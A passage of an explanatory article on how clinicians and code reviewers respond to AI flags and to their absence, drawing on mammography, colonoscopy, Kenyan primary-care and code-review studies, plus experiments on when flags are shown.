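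This is still reassuring. Most women in the AI group had one reader instead of two, and readings fell by 44 percent. If radiologists had also become much less careful with low-scoring mammograms, interval cancers would probably have risen.

The higher sensitivity is weaker evidence that radiologists missed less. Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. With AI, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Even with no fall in interval cancers, sensitivity would have risen to 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76), or about 78 percent. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms within the follow-up period. Finding them early may benefit some women, but others may be treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them.

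### How a better total can hide a loss

Radiologists in the AI group could have found more cancers overall while missing more of those the AI gave a low score. The rough calculation below shows how large that loss could be. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* reports that, in a separate cohort, the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave the top score to 87 percent of screen-detected cancers and 45 percent of interval cancers. The first two columns of numbers apply those percentages to the sensitivity in MASAI's standard group. The last two are invented, but both match the sensitivity in the AI group.

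| AI score | Cancers | Found without AI | Found with AI, no loss | Found with AI, hidden loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 761 | 643 (84%) | 710 (93%) | 745 (98%) |
| 1 to 9 | 239 | 95 (40%) | 95 (40%) | 60 (25%) |
| All | 1,000 | 738 (74%) | 805 (81%) | 805 (81%) |

In the last column, radiologists using AI find 102 more of the high-scoring cancers than they would without it, but miss 35 more of the low-scoring ones. Overall, they find 67 more cancers, and the number of interval cancers falls. Women as a group are better off, but the programme could do better still if it kept the gain and prevented the loss, which is not visible in the totals.

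Such a loss is harder to detect because only some interval cancers are visible at screening. If 31 percent of the interval cancers in MASAI's standard group were visible at screening, as in the Swiss study, radiologists missed about 0.55 visible cancers per 1,000 women. An increase of a third in those misses would raise the interval cancer rate by only about 10 percent, which the trial could not rule out.

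Researchers can look for a hidden loss by counting cancers separately for each AI score. Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, told Allegretto that her team is running the AI on the standard group's mammograms to compare radiologists' performance on low- and high-risk examinations. The team is also checking which interval cancers were visible in retrospect.

For low-scoring mammograms, the fairest comparison would be between the one radiologist who uses AI and the first reader in the standard group. Comparing that radiologist with both standard readers would mix the effect of the AI with the loss of the second reader. To separate reliance on a low score from crowding-out, the researchers would also have to analyse mammograms with and without marks separately.

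### A "normal" tag and a second alert in Germany

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women in the German screening programme. Between July 2021 and February 2023, 119 radiologists read the women's mammograms, with two radiologists reading each examination. Each could choose, case by case, whether to use a viewer with an AI system from Vara, a company that helped carry out the study. An examination counted in the AI group if at least one of its two readers used the viewer.

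The viewer tagged more than half of the examinations "normal". It also had a safety net. The radiologist first judged the examination without marks. If they found nothing suspicious in an examination that the AI had rated highly suspicious, an alert showed the suspicious area and prompted them to reconsider.

Eisemann and colleagues estimate that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, after adjusting for which radiologists read each examination and for the AI's classification. Recalls did not increase. Ductal carcinoma in situ accounted for about 0.6 of the 1.0 additional cancers per 1,000 women, and the increase in invasive cancers could be due to chance.

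Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. The tag may have led them to search less, and the AI viewer encouraged quick reading by offering a list of only tagged cases. But the tagged mammograms were probably also easier to read. The researchers could not measure reading times in the control group, so they could not compare how long radiologists spend on similar mammograms without the viewer.

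The AI also classified the control group's mammograms, so we can compare what radiologists found in the examinations that it considered normal.

| Examinations that the AI classed as normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Discussed at a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 10,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

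Radiologists found cancer only about half as often in the AI group. Reliance on a "normal" tag would produce such a gap, but the evidence is weak. The numbers are small, and a simple 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.31 to 1.00. The choice of viewer could also explain the gap. Some radiologists preferred a standard viewer for difficult cases, partly because it let them enlarge all four images at once, and this could have moved cancers into the control group. If the tag had made radiologists clear cases too readily, they should also have sent fewer to a consensus conference or recalled fewer women, but they did neither.

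Even if the tag caused the whole gap, it would have led radiologists to miss far fewer cancers than the safety net helped them find. At the control group's rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found 36 cancers in tagged examinations instead of 20, a difference of 16. The safety net appeared 2,233 times, and radiologists accepted it 1,077 times. Of the women in those accepted cases, 204 had cancer.

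Eisemann and colleagues say that radiologists would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers, which is probably too strong. In many cases the other radiologist was reading without AI and might have flagged the case. Some radiologists may also have passed doubtful cases more readily because they knew the safety net would alert them if they were wrong. But the loss of 16 would cancel the gain only if radiologists would have missed fewer than one in twelve of the 204 without the safety net.

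Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and only follow-up can show how many of those women had cancer. The 2025 results include no interval cancers, so they also can't show how many cancers both the AI and the radiologists missed. Eisemann and colleagues planned to examine this after two to three years. They also note that the radiologists were still new to the AI and might change their behaviour as they got used to it.

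### Flags that radiologists turned down in Stockholm

In ScreenTrustCAD, a study of about 55,000 women at a Stockholm hospital, two radiologists judged each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as a third reader. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, radiologists decided in a consensus discussion whether to recall the woman. The presence or absence of AI marks could not influence the initial search, although radiologists may have searched a little less carefully because they knew that the AI would also check.

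The AI could therefore help detect more cancers only if radiologists acted on its flags. *Study finds radiologists less likely to recall breast cancer cases flagged only by AI* (Iversen, 2025) reports how often they did. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Women recalled | Cancer among those recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
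| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| Both radiologists | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |

Radiologists recalled women flagged only by AI about a third as often as women flagged by only one radiologist, yet cancer was over six times as common among the AI-flagged women they recalled. Iversen describes this as a gap in trust, and radiologists may well have been too sceptical of the AI. But they recalled so few of the AI-flagged women that they probably chose only the most suspicious cases. Cancer may have been far less common among those they did not recall, and researchers would need these women's later diagnoses to find out how many had it.

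The low cancer rate among women flagged by both radiologists suggests that the AI had flagged none of these cases. If so, radiologists recalled more than half of the women despite the absence of an AI flag, and nearly all of those recalled did not have cancer. Giving more weight to the absence of a flag would have spared many of them further tests, at the risk of missing the 14 cancers per 1,000. Radiologists may have relied on it too little in this setting, unlike in the mammogram experiments.

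### Performance after the AI is switched off

All of these programmes measured what doctors find while an AI system is in use. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) asked whether doctors who regularly use AI in colonoscopy become worse at finding adenomas (bowel growths that can turn into cancer) when they work without it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies before AI came into routine use and in 22.4 percent afterwards.

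This is compatible with the good results of AI during colonoscopy. The same review describes two randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection from 40.4 to 54.8 percent and from 20.3 to 29.1 percent. Doctors could find more adenomas with AI and fewer once it is off. The fall occurred with no system running, so doctors could not have been reassured by the absence of a mark. They may have lost some skill, or got used to waiting for a mark.

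The before-and-after design does not rule out other explanations, and the review treats the result as a reason for further research. Patients, staffing or workload may have changed between the two periods. Once doctors have AI, they may save it for the patients they think most likely to have adenomas, which would lower the detection rate among patients examined without it even if the doctors' skill had not changed. A stronger study would introduce AI to clinics in random order and have doctors examine a random sample of patients without it throughout the study.

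If the effect is real, it complicates every comparison between doctors with AI and doctors without it. Suppose a clinic's doctors found adenomas in 28 percent of patients before it bought an AI system, and now find them in 30 percent with the system and 22 percent without. A comparison made today would show an 8-point benefit from AI, although the detection rate with AI is only 2 points higher than it was before the purchase. PRAIM could have this problem, because at least 108 of its 119 radiologists read mammograms in both groups. MASAI is less likely to have it if the radiologists who read for the standard group did little work with AI.

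## Reviewing flags raised by language models

A mammography system looks for breast cancer, so a radiologist knows that it will not flag a broken rib. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are not limited to one type of problem. A model that reads Mrs. Hale's chart can comment on the warfarin interaction, the gabapentin dose, a missing blood pressure reading or a diagnosis that doesn't fit her symptoms, although nobody has written a rule for any of these.

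A language model should leave fewer risks unscreened than rule-based software, but those that remain are harder to identify. If rule-based software gives no alert about gabapentin, the hospital can look up whether the software has a kidney rule for the drug. If a language model doesn't mention gabapentin, it may have compared the dose with the kidney result and wrongly accepted it, or it may never have made the comparison. Dr. Reyes can't tell which happened, and he has no list of rules to consult. Whether the model makes the comparison can also vary from chart to chart, because it depends on the model's instructions and on what the doctor wrote in the notes.

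The flags a language model raises are a poor guide to what it checked. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities of leading AI systems as "jagged", because they excel at some difficult tasks and fail at some simple ones. Dr. Reyes could reasonably assume that a pharmacist who pointed out a subtle interaction would also have noticed an obvious overdose, but he has less reason to assume this about a language model.

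A language model can also explain its flags in fluent prose. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* points out that such explanations can help physicians understand and verify a suggested diagnosis. They could also make weak advice sound convincing. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this concern plausible but notes that none of the studies it identified tested the concern directly. Even a sound explanation supports only the flag it comes with. A good explanation of the warfarin flag is not evidence that the gabapentin dose is safe, but it may make Dr. Reyes feel that someone has read the chart carefully.

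### Graded warnings in Nairobi clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a year's supervised internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that checks the officers' work during each visit. When an officer finishes typing the complaint, notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines, the record system sends everything written so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Red opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge, yellow shows a bell that the officer can ignore, and green shows a tick.

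An early version showed nothing when the model had no concerns, and officers waited in case a warning was still coming. Showing a tick instead solved this problem, but an explicit sign that all is well probably reassures people more than silence does. Penda also limited red alerts to fewer of the gaps in a patient's history, because acting on all of them would have required too large a change in how officers worked. Like prescribing software, the system is therefore designed not to flag some problems in red.

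Between January and April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits and 106 clinicians. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. The main analysis starts in March, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool. The error rates in the table are calculated from the relative reduction in errors and the number of visits needed to prevent one error, both of which Korom and colleagues report.

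| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

The physicians looked for errors of every kind, so these totals include problems that the model didn't flag. If the tool had made clinicians much less careful about those problems, the extra errors would have offset some or all of the gain. Korom and colleagues also found no type of error that was more common with the tool.

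The totals could still hide a smaller loss. In visits with at least one red alert about the diagnosis, diagnostic errors were 31.5 percent less frequent with the tool, about twice the overall reduction. The tool presumably helped less in the other visits, but the main results don't show whether errors there fell, stayed level or rose.

Some of the improvement may also reflect fuller notes more than better care. The physicians saw only what clinicians wrote, and clinicians with the tool wrote more, about 600 characters per visit by the end compared with 490. An officer who had always asked about allergies but seldom recorded the answer would appear to have improved by starting to record it. OpenAI, which makes the model, paid for the study, recruited the physicians and took part in the analysis. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 percent in the other group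 said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

### What a green tick was worth

Korom and colleagues also compared the physicians' ratings with the last colour that the model gave in each category.

| Last colour | Diagnostic error | Treatment error | Error in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |

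Treatments with a green tick were half as likely to contain an error as those with a red alert, but a third of them still did. For tests, the colour was unrelated to errors. These rates may exaggerate the number of real mistakes, because the physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error. Their agreement on treatment errors was only 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But even if half of the errors were matters of opinion, a clinician who stopped checking whenever they saw a green tick would miss many problems.

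The study collected almost exactly the data needed to test whether clinicians stopped checking. For the group without AI Consult, the tool ran in a "shadow mode" that recorded its colours without showing them. Researchers could therefore compare errors in visits rated green (no concerns) between clinicians who saw the green tick and those who saw nothing. More errors among clinicians who saw the tick would suggest that they relied on it. However, the main results give a single error rate for each colour, without separating the groups.

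Such a comparison should use the first colour in each visit, not the last. A clinician who sees a red alert and corrects the treatment will usually end with yellow or green, so when clinicians can see the colours, more of the difficult visits end in green. The first colour is also imperfect, because the tool affected it too. The share of visits that began with a red alert in at least one category fell from about 45 percent at the start of the study to 35 percent by the end in the AI group, but stayed between 45 and 50 percent in the other group.

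That fall is the study's best evidence against dependence on the tool. If clinicians had started to leave problems for the model to catch, their first attempts should have drawn more red alerts. They seem to have learned from the alerts, which fits the idea of added caution. But some may have learned only how to avoid a pop-up, for instance by always entering vital signs. Penda was also coaching clinicians and sending each a ranking of how often they left red alerts unresolved. And the improvement concerns problems that the model often flags, so it may not extend to those it rarely flags.

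The alerts took time mostly by making visits longer. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. A clinician who can extend a visit doesn't have to choose between the alert and the patient's other problems, so alerts are unlikely to crowd out those problems in this setting, as they might when time is short. The next patient may have to wait longer instead.

Staff filed seven safety reports about patients in the AI group. In three cases, the model had not suggested a safer alternative. These cases involved, respectively, a child's misdiagnosed peptic ulcer, a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy, and an overlooked positive test for *H. pylori*, a stomach infection. In the pregnancy case, it is unclear whether the model assessed the drug incorrectly or did not take the pregnancy into account. In three other cases, the model had given a red or yellow warning that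 might have prevented the harm, but the clinician did not see it or did not act on it.

### The trial that followed

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) reports a randomised trial designed mainly to measure patient outcomes. The trial included 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. According to the medical news site ReachMD, the researchers assigned 52 clinical officers to use AI Consult and 51 to use the same record system without it. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days (such as death or unresolved symptoms), occurred in 2.2 percent of visits with the tool and 2.0 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

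WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) instead reports a 23 percent decrease in treatment failures, which was also not statistically significant. Statistical adjustment for differences between clinicians or patients might explain the discrepancy. Either way, the trial was too small to detect a meaningful difference. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told WEMU that doing so would take about 139,000 people because treatment failures are so rare in primary care.

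Treatment failure would include harm from problems the model had not raised, but the trial had too few failures to detect a modest increase in such harm. The trial's other measures were more favourable. Six Kenyan family physicians judged that clinicians with the tool made better diagnoses and treatment plans. Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's high-severity alerts and judged more than 90 percent of them safe and appropriate, according to epocrates, another medical site. To find out what the tool misses, experts would have to review a sample of visits with green ticks just as carefully.

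A flag can widen a clinician's search, as one case from the clinics shows. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. A yellow message pointed out his fast heart rate and advised her to check his heart. She listened with a stethoscope and heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," she told WEMU. The model had only the heart rate as evidence, and Njeri found the murmur because the flag prompted her to examine the boy again.

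### When the advice is wrong

AI Consult's warnings were mostly sound, so the Penda studies provide little evidence about what clinicians do when a language model misleads them. In *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, van Zyl (2026) cites a randomised trial in which physicians using a leading model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses, even when its output was wrong. This agrees with the experiments in which wrong suggestions misled radiologists and GPs. The trial concerned advice that physicians could see, so it is not evidence that they overlook problems the model never raised.

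The distinction is harder to draw for a written assessment than for an alert. Suppose a model attributes Mrs. Hale's confusion to her infection and gives a persuasive explanation. If the real cause is gabapentin, the assessment is wrong and also omits the problem Dr. Reyes needs to find. If he accepts it, he commits both kinds of error. Researchers who count only wrong final diagnoses can't tell whether a physician believed a bad explanation or stopped looking for a better one.

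Physicians don't always follow a language model, even when they should. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. A later trial found a modest improvement. In both studies, the physicians may have been too sceptical of good advice, asked the wrong questions, or been helped by some answers and hindered by others.

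Experience may affect how much people check. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, gave 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians a system that combined risk predictions with written recommendations. Senior clinicians explored the underlying data more actively than junior ones. The clinicians became more confident with the system but were about as accurate as before. This could lead people to stop searching too early, but a sample of 16 is too small to tell us much about that.

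### Code reviewers who start from a model's review

Code review offers a better test of whether people look beyond a model's flags. Before a team accepts a change to a program, another developer usually reads the code and comments on any problems. Language models can now write such reviews too. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 problems in 12 short programs, then analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience.

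In a third of the reviews, developers worked unaided. In another third, they started from a review by ChatGPT, which then used GPT-4, and could delete, edit or add comments. In the rest, they started from a review that identified every planted problem. The researchers had written it themselves and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but presented it as automatically generated.

| Measure | Unaided | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
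|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems in the review provided (average) | None provided | 42% | 100% |
| Planted problems in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All problems reported, per review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Kept from the review provided | None provided | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Added by the developer | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
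| Average time | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |

Developers who started from ChatGPT's review reported about four more problems each but found no more of the planted ones. The planted problems were more serious on average. Two independent developers rated them 2.2 on a scale from 1 to 3, compared with 1.6 for the other problems ChatGPT had raised. One planted bug that ChatGPT missed made a program convert numbers to base 8 when the user asked for base 16. Starting from ChatGPT's review also didn't save time, although the differences in time could be due to chance.

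Tufano and colleagues conclude that the automated reviews biased developers, who found hardly any planted problems beyond those ChatGPT had listed. The size of this effect depends on how many of ChatGPT's missed problems developers would have found unaided, which the averages don't show. Suppose unaided developers would find half of all planted problems, including half of those ChatGPT missed. Developers who kept ChatGPT's 42 percent and found half of the remaining 58 percent would have finished with 71 percent. They finished with 50 percent, so they found only about 14 percent of the problems ChatGPT had missed.

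But the same problems may be easy for both people and models to find. If unaided developers mostly found the problems that ChatGPT also found, they too would have caught only about 14 percent of those it missed, and the automated review would have done no harm. The actual effect probably lies between these two cases. The researchers have published their data, so anyone could check how often unaided developers found each problem that ChatGPT missed.

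The experiment was also too small to rule out a large effect on reporting of the planted problems overall. The researchers estimated that the odds of reporting one were almost exactly the same with ChatGPT's review as without it, but the margin of error ranges from half the odds to twice the odds.

Unaided developers commented on 484 different lines in total, compared with 371 for those who started from ChatGPT's reviews. This difference is weaker evidence of a narrower search than it looks, because everyone who reviewed a given program with ChatGPT's help started from the same comments and kept most of them. Their reviews would overlap even if each developer had then searched the whole program as thoroughly as someone working alone. The average number of lines per review did not clearly differ between the two groups.

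The complete reviews give some evidence against crowding-out, because starting from four correct flags did not noticeably reduce how many further problems developers found. Unaided developers reported 7.7 problems per program, including about two of the four planted ones, which leaves about 5.7 others. Developers with the complete review added 5.6 of their own. However, these further problems were mostly less serious, and the review left no planted problem for developers to miss. Leaving one serious problem out of each complete review would have tested directly whether correct flags draw attention away from it.

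One program comes close to testing whether developers rely on the absence of flags. ChatGPT's review of a Python stopwatch program raised no issues, although the program contained four planted problems. Developers who received that review were like doctors whose alert system is on but gives no alert. But the 24 reviews were spread over 12 programs, so only about two developers can have seen ChatGPT's review of this one.

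Existing review comments can also help people find particular types of bug that they would otherwise have overlooked, according to an earlier experiment with 85 participants cited by Tufano and colleagues. A comment about one unchecked input may remind a developer to look for others, but it would not help them find a different kind of problem elsewhere.

Eye tracking could show where developers stop looking. *Same Scrutiny, More Time (2026)* used programs with planted faults and labelled some of the code as AI-generated for some participants, while leaving the same code unlabelled for others. The labels showed who had supposedly written the code, not where a fault might be, so they were not flags. Researchers could use the same design with flags and compare how long people spend on an unflagged fault with and without a flag nearby.

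### Findings that a model leaves out

A model can omit a danger that it would have reported if asked a broader question. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested this with 64 invented radiology cases. Each case described a lung nodule and a second, urgent finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure or air leaking into the abdomen. Four language models mentioned the urgent finding almost every time when told to report all clinically significant findings, but often left it out when told to provide a detailed work-up of the nodule.

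Shin calls the difference the "inattentional gap", by analogy with people who fail to notice something unexpected while they concentrate on a task. For a given model and case, let *R*(open) be 1 if the model reports the danger under the broad instruction and 0 if it doesn't, and let *R*(task) be the same for the narrow instruction. Then:

gap = *R*(open) − *R*(task)

Shin averages this only over cases where *R*(open) is 1. This leaves out dangers the model would not have reported anyway, which separates omission from inability.

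GPT-4o, the model behind AI Consult, reported only 8 percent of the urgent findings under the narrow instruction. Claude Haiku 4.5, which did best of the four, reported 53 percent. With an even stricter instruction, to report the nodule and mention nothing else, every model reported zero. That result is the least surprising, because the models did what the instruction required. The 8 percent is more worrying, because a doctor who asks for a work-up of a nodule has not asked the model to leave out a collapsed lung, and a human colleague would almost certainly mention it.

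The gap ranged from minimal to complete across seven models, so its size can't be predicted for any particular product. One leading model reliably reported the dangers even when given a narrow task. AI Consult also asks GPT-4o for concerns about several parts of the visit, which is a much broader task than Shin's. But its prompt defines each category and gives examples of what deserves a warning, and the model might be more likely to leave out a problem that fits none of them.

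Shin also argues that a model's omissions and a person's could compound. If the model leaves out a danger, the person overseeing it may not look for what is missing, because they trust a model that is usually accurate. The experiments tested only models, so Shin relies on earlier research for the claim about people, including a study in which 83 percent of radiologists searching for lung nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla on the scan.

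The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much compounding could matter. Students missed 49.1 percent of errors with no software, 8.3 percent when a correct alert appeared, and 77.8 percent when the software was faulty. The table applies those rates to the share of urgent findings that each of Shin's models reported. One column assumes people search for omitted findings as well as they would without software, and the other assumes they search as poorly as the students did with faulty software.

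| Model and instruction | Reported by the model | Missed by people, normal search | Missed by people, reduced search |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | Not applicable | 49% | Not applicable |
| Any of the four, broad | About 100% | 8% | 8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, narrow | 53% | 27% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, narrow | 48% | 29% | 44% |
| GPT-4o, narrow | 8% | 46% | 72% |

Spotting prescribing errors and spotting radiology findings are different tasks, so the exact figures mean little, but the pattern is useful. Even a model that omits most dangers does no harm if people keep searching as usual, because it still catches a few that they would have missed. But if they search less, the same model leaves them much worse off than having no model. A narrow instruction could therefore make a helpful model harmful without any visible change on the screen.

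The two omissions may also share a cause. If Dr. Reyes asks a chatbot whether metronidazole is safe with warfarin, he is probably already thinking about warfarin and not about gabapentin, and his question limits the answer to the risk he had noticed. In that case he might have missed the overdose without the model too, and it would be wrong to blame the answer for distracting him. But he may feel that the model has given him a second chance to notice the overdose when it has not. A tool that reviews the whole chart without waiting for a question, as AI Consult does, avoids this problem.

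Models can also be too ready to accept reassurance from other software. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked language models to look for security flaws in code and gave them notes that supposedly came from an automated analysis. Some notes falsely described a necessary safety check as present, and others falsely described one as missing. False assurances reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, while false alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. After a false alarm, the models often looked for the check and found it.

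The radiologists studied by Taib and colleagues behaved like the models, though not necessarily for the same reasons. They dismissed many false marks but missed cancers that had no mark. Unlike an alarm, which points to something to check, an assurance removes the reason to look. Adding a language model between a faulty checker and a human reviewer may therefore not protect the reviewer from the checker's omissions. If the checker wrongly passes a piece of code, the model may agree, and the reviewer then sees what appear to be two independent opinions that the code is safe.

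### How far the clinical findings carry over

The tendency to follow wrong advice is probably the clinical finding that best applies to flags raised by language models. It has appeared with electrocardiogram readings, prescribing alerts, mammogram ratings and now language models, and a fluent explanation is unlikely to make bad advice less persuasive.

It is harder to predict how much people will rely on the absence of a flag. In the mammogram and prescribing experiments, people missed more problems of a kind that they could expect the system to catch. People who use a language model may expect it to catch everything, which would extend this effect to a much wider range of problems. However, cases with no flags at all are less common with language models. Nearly half of Penda's visits began with a red alert, and ChatGPT raised about nine issues in an average program. Reviewers will more often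 face several flags along with a problem that was not flagged. Clinical evidence is most limited for that situation, and the code-review experiment is too small to make up for it.

How common the problems are should also matter. Volunteers and radiologists searching for rare cancers find almost nothing in unmarked images, so they get little reward for searching them. Penda's clinicians made treatment errors in about half of all visits, so a clinician who looked again after a green tick would often find something to correct. Cancer screening is a better guide than Penda to work where a model's reviewer almost never finds a serious problem, such as checking thousands of routine program changes for a rare security flaw.

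The benefit of the flags will also depend on how many problems clinicians miss without them. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports the researchers' caution that the Kenyan trial's findings may not apply in richer countries, where standards of care are already high. Clinicians who miss few problems alone have less to gain from correct flags and more to lose if they begin to search less. Suppose they miss 20 percent of problems unaided, 8 percent with a correct flag and 40 percent when the model raises nothing. The model would then have to flag more than 62.5 percent of problems to reduce the share they miss. If they missed 50 percent unaided, 60 percent when the model raised nothing and still 8 percent with a correct flag, it would need to flag only about 19 percent.

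## Experiments on how and when flags are shown

A hospital can rarely make its system catch more problems, but it can choose when flags appear, what the screen shows when there are none, and what staff learn about the system's mistakes. Melina Kunar's laboratory at the University of Warwick has run several experiments on these choices, using much the same task as its 2017 mammogram experiments with untrained volunteers.

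In most of these experiments, a cancer can have a red box around it, a box elsewhere in the breast, or no box. Changing how or when the boxes are shown can reduce missed cancers in one of these cases, or false alarms on healthy images with a box, without affecting the other errors.

### Searching before the marks appear

A box shown with the image can draw the reader's attention before they have searched, and the absence of a box can reassure them just as early. Neither can happen if the reader has to search and answer before any boxes appear. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) compared the two approaches with 20 students, who read 1,000 mammograms in each of two sessions, a tenth of which contained a cancer. In one session the boxes appeared with the image. In the other they appeared only after the student had answered, and the student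 then answered again.

Students missed 21 percent of cancers when they searched before the boxes appeared and 29 percent when the boxes appeared immediately. False alarms did not differ significantly. Searching first helped most clearly with cancers where the box was in the wrong place. For cancers with no box, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.14). Searching first therefore seems to protect people from being misled by misplaced boxes, but the experiment did not show that it helps them find cancers the system does not flag.

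One reason could be that students knew the boxes were coming. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people covered less of the image on their first search when marks would follow than when they had no system. She considers her result evidence against this worry. But she compared searching first with seeing the boxes immediately, so her experiment can't show whether students searched less than they would have with no system.

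Even the gain with misplaced boxes may be smaller than it looks because, as in the 2017 experiments, students did not have to say where the cancer was. They averaged 1.25 seconds on the first answer and only 0.52 seconds on the second. Kunar concludes that they did not search again and probably took the box as a sign that they had missed something. If so, they were credited with finding some cancers when the box had only prompted them to guess. However, students raised about as many false alarms on healthy images with a box whichever way the boxes appeared. Kunar recorded both answers, so she could check how many of the credited cancers students had already reported before seeing the box.

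However, students missed more of the correctly boxed cancers when they searched first (11 percent) than when the boxes appeared from the start (6 percent). Kunar suggests that people who have committed themselves to an answer are more willing to dismiss a box that contradicts it.

Because of this cost, the net benefit depends on how good the system is. If the overall figures of 21 and 29 percent give equal weight to the three kinds of cancer, students missed an average of 26 percent of the cancers without a correct box when they searched first, and 40.5 percent when the boxes appeared at once. Let *q* be the share of cancers that the system boxes correctly. Searching first then reduces total misses only when

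14.5(1 − *q*) > 5*q*, or *q* < 0.74

If the overall figures instead weight each kind of cancer by how often it occurred, the threshold is about 0.85. Either way, with a system that correctly marks 90 percent of cancers, searching first would have increased total misses at these rates. The calculation assumes that people would trust such a system no more than this one. If they trusted it more, searching unaided first would help more.

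US radiologists have for years had to interpret a mammogram before seeing any marks from computer-aided detection (CAD). According to the review *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, the Food and Drug Administration requires this and forbids them to disregard findings that CAD leaves unmarked. Radiologists in the large American studies that found no more cancers with CAD should therefore have searched each mammogram before seeing the marks. Either the rule offers limited protection or radiologists did not always follow it.

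The viewer in the German PRAIM study hid the marks during the reader's first search, so they could not distract the reader, but it showed the "normal" tag from the start. A viewer would have to hide the tag too to keep it from reassuring readers before they finish that search.

The second look took students about 40 percent as long as the first. At that rate, a radiologist who reads an examination in 30 seconds would need another 12 seconds, which adds about 20 minutes for every 100 examinations. The added time could be lower in practice, since many examinations would have no mark to consider.

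Outside mammography, the GPs in Goddard's study and the intensive-care doctors in the simulated ward also decided before seeing the computer's advice, and they rejected much of the bad advice. But neither study had a group that saw the advice first, so their results don't measure how much deciding first helped.

### Marks on request

Readers who can call up marks when they want them avoid unnecessary distraction and spend extra time only on difficult cases. In another of Kunar's experiments, students answered first and could then ask to see the boxes, which they did on 34 percent of images. They asked only slightly more often when there was a cancer (40 percent) than when there was none (35 percent), and the difference could be due to chance.

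The weakness of showing boxes only on request is that someone who has overlooked a cancer often has no reason to ask for help. Students missed more cancers when they had to request boxes (32 percent, compared with 26 percent when boxes were shown at once), mainly because they never saw many of the correct boxes. But they raised fewer false alarms with boxes on request (17 percent, compared with 30 percent). For cancers with a misplaced box or no box, the two displays did not differ significantly.

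Drew, Guthrie and Reback found that marks on request did not reduce detection of unmarked targets, which seems to conflict with these results. But they compared marks on request with no marks, while Kunar compared them with marks shown at once. Drew and colleagues also awarded points for good performance, which may have encouraged people to use the marks. Marks on request may do little harm because people who rarely ask for them are mostly working unaided.

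In *A Comparative Analysis of the Use of Computer-aided Detection Systems*, Sabo and Sarno (2024) divided 50 students into five groups and had them search for a T among Ls in 13-layer displays that imitated three-dimensional breast scans. Students who could request marks from the detection system did not perform significantly differently from those who had no marks.

### Graded marks and lower thresholds

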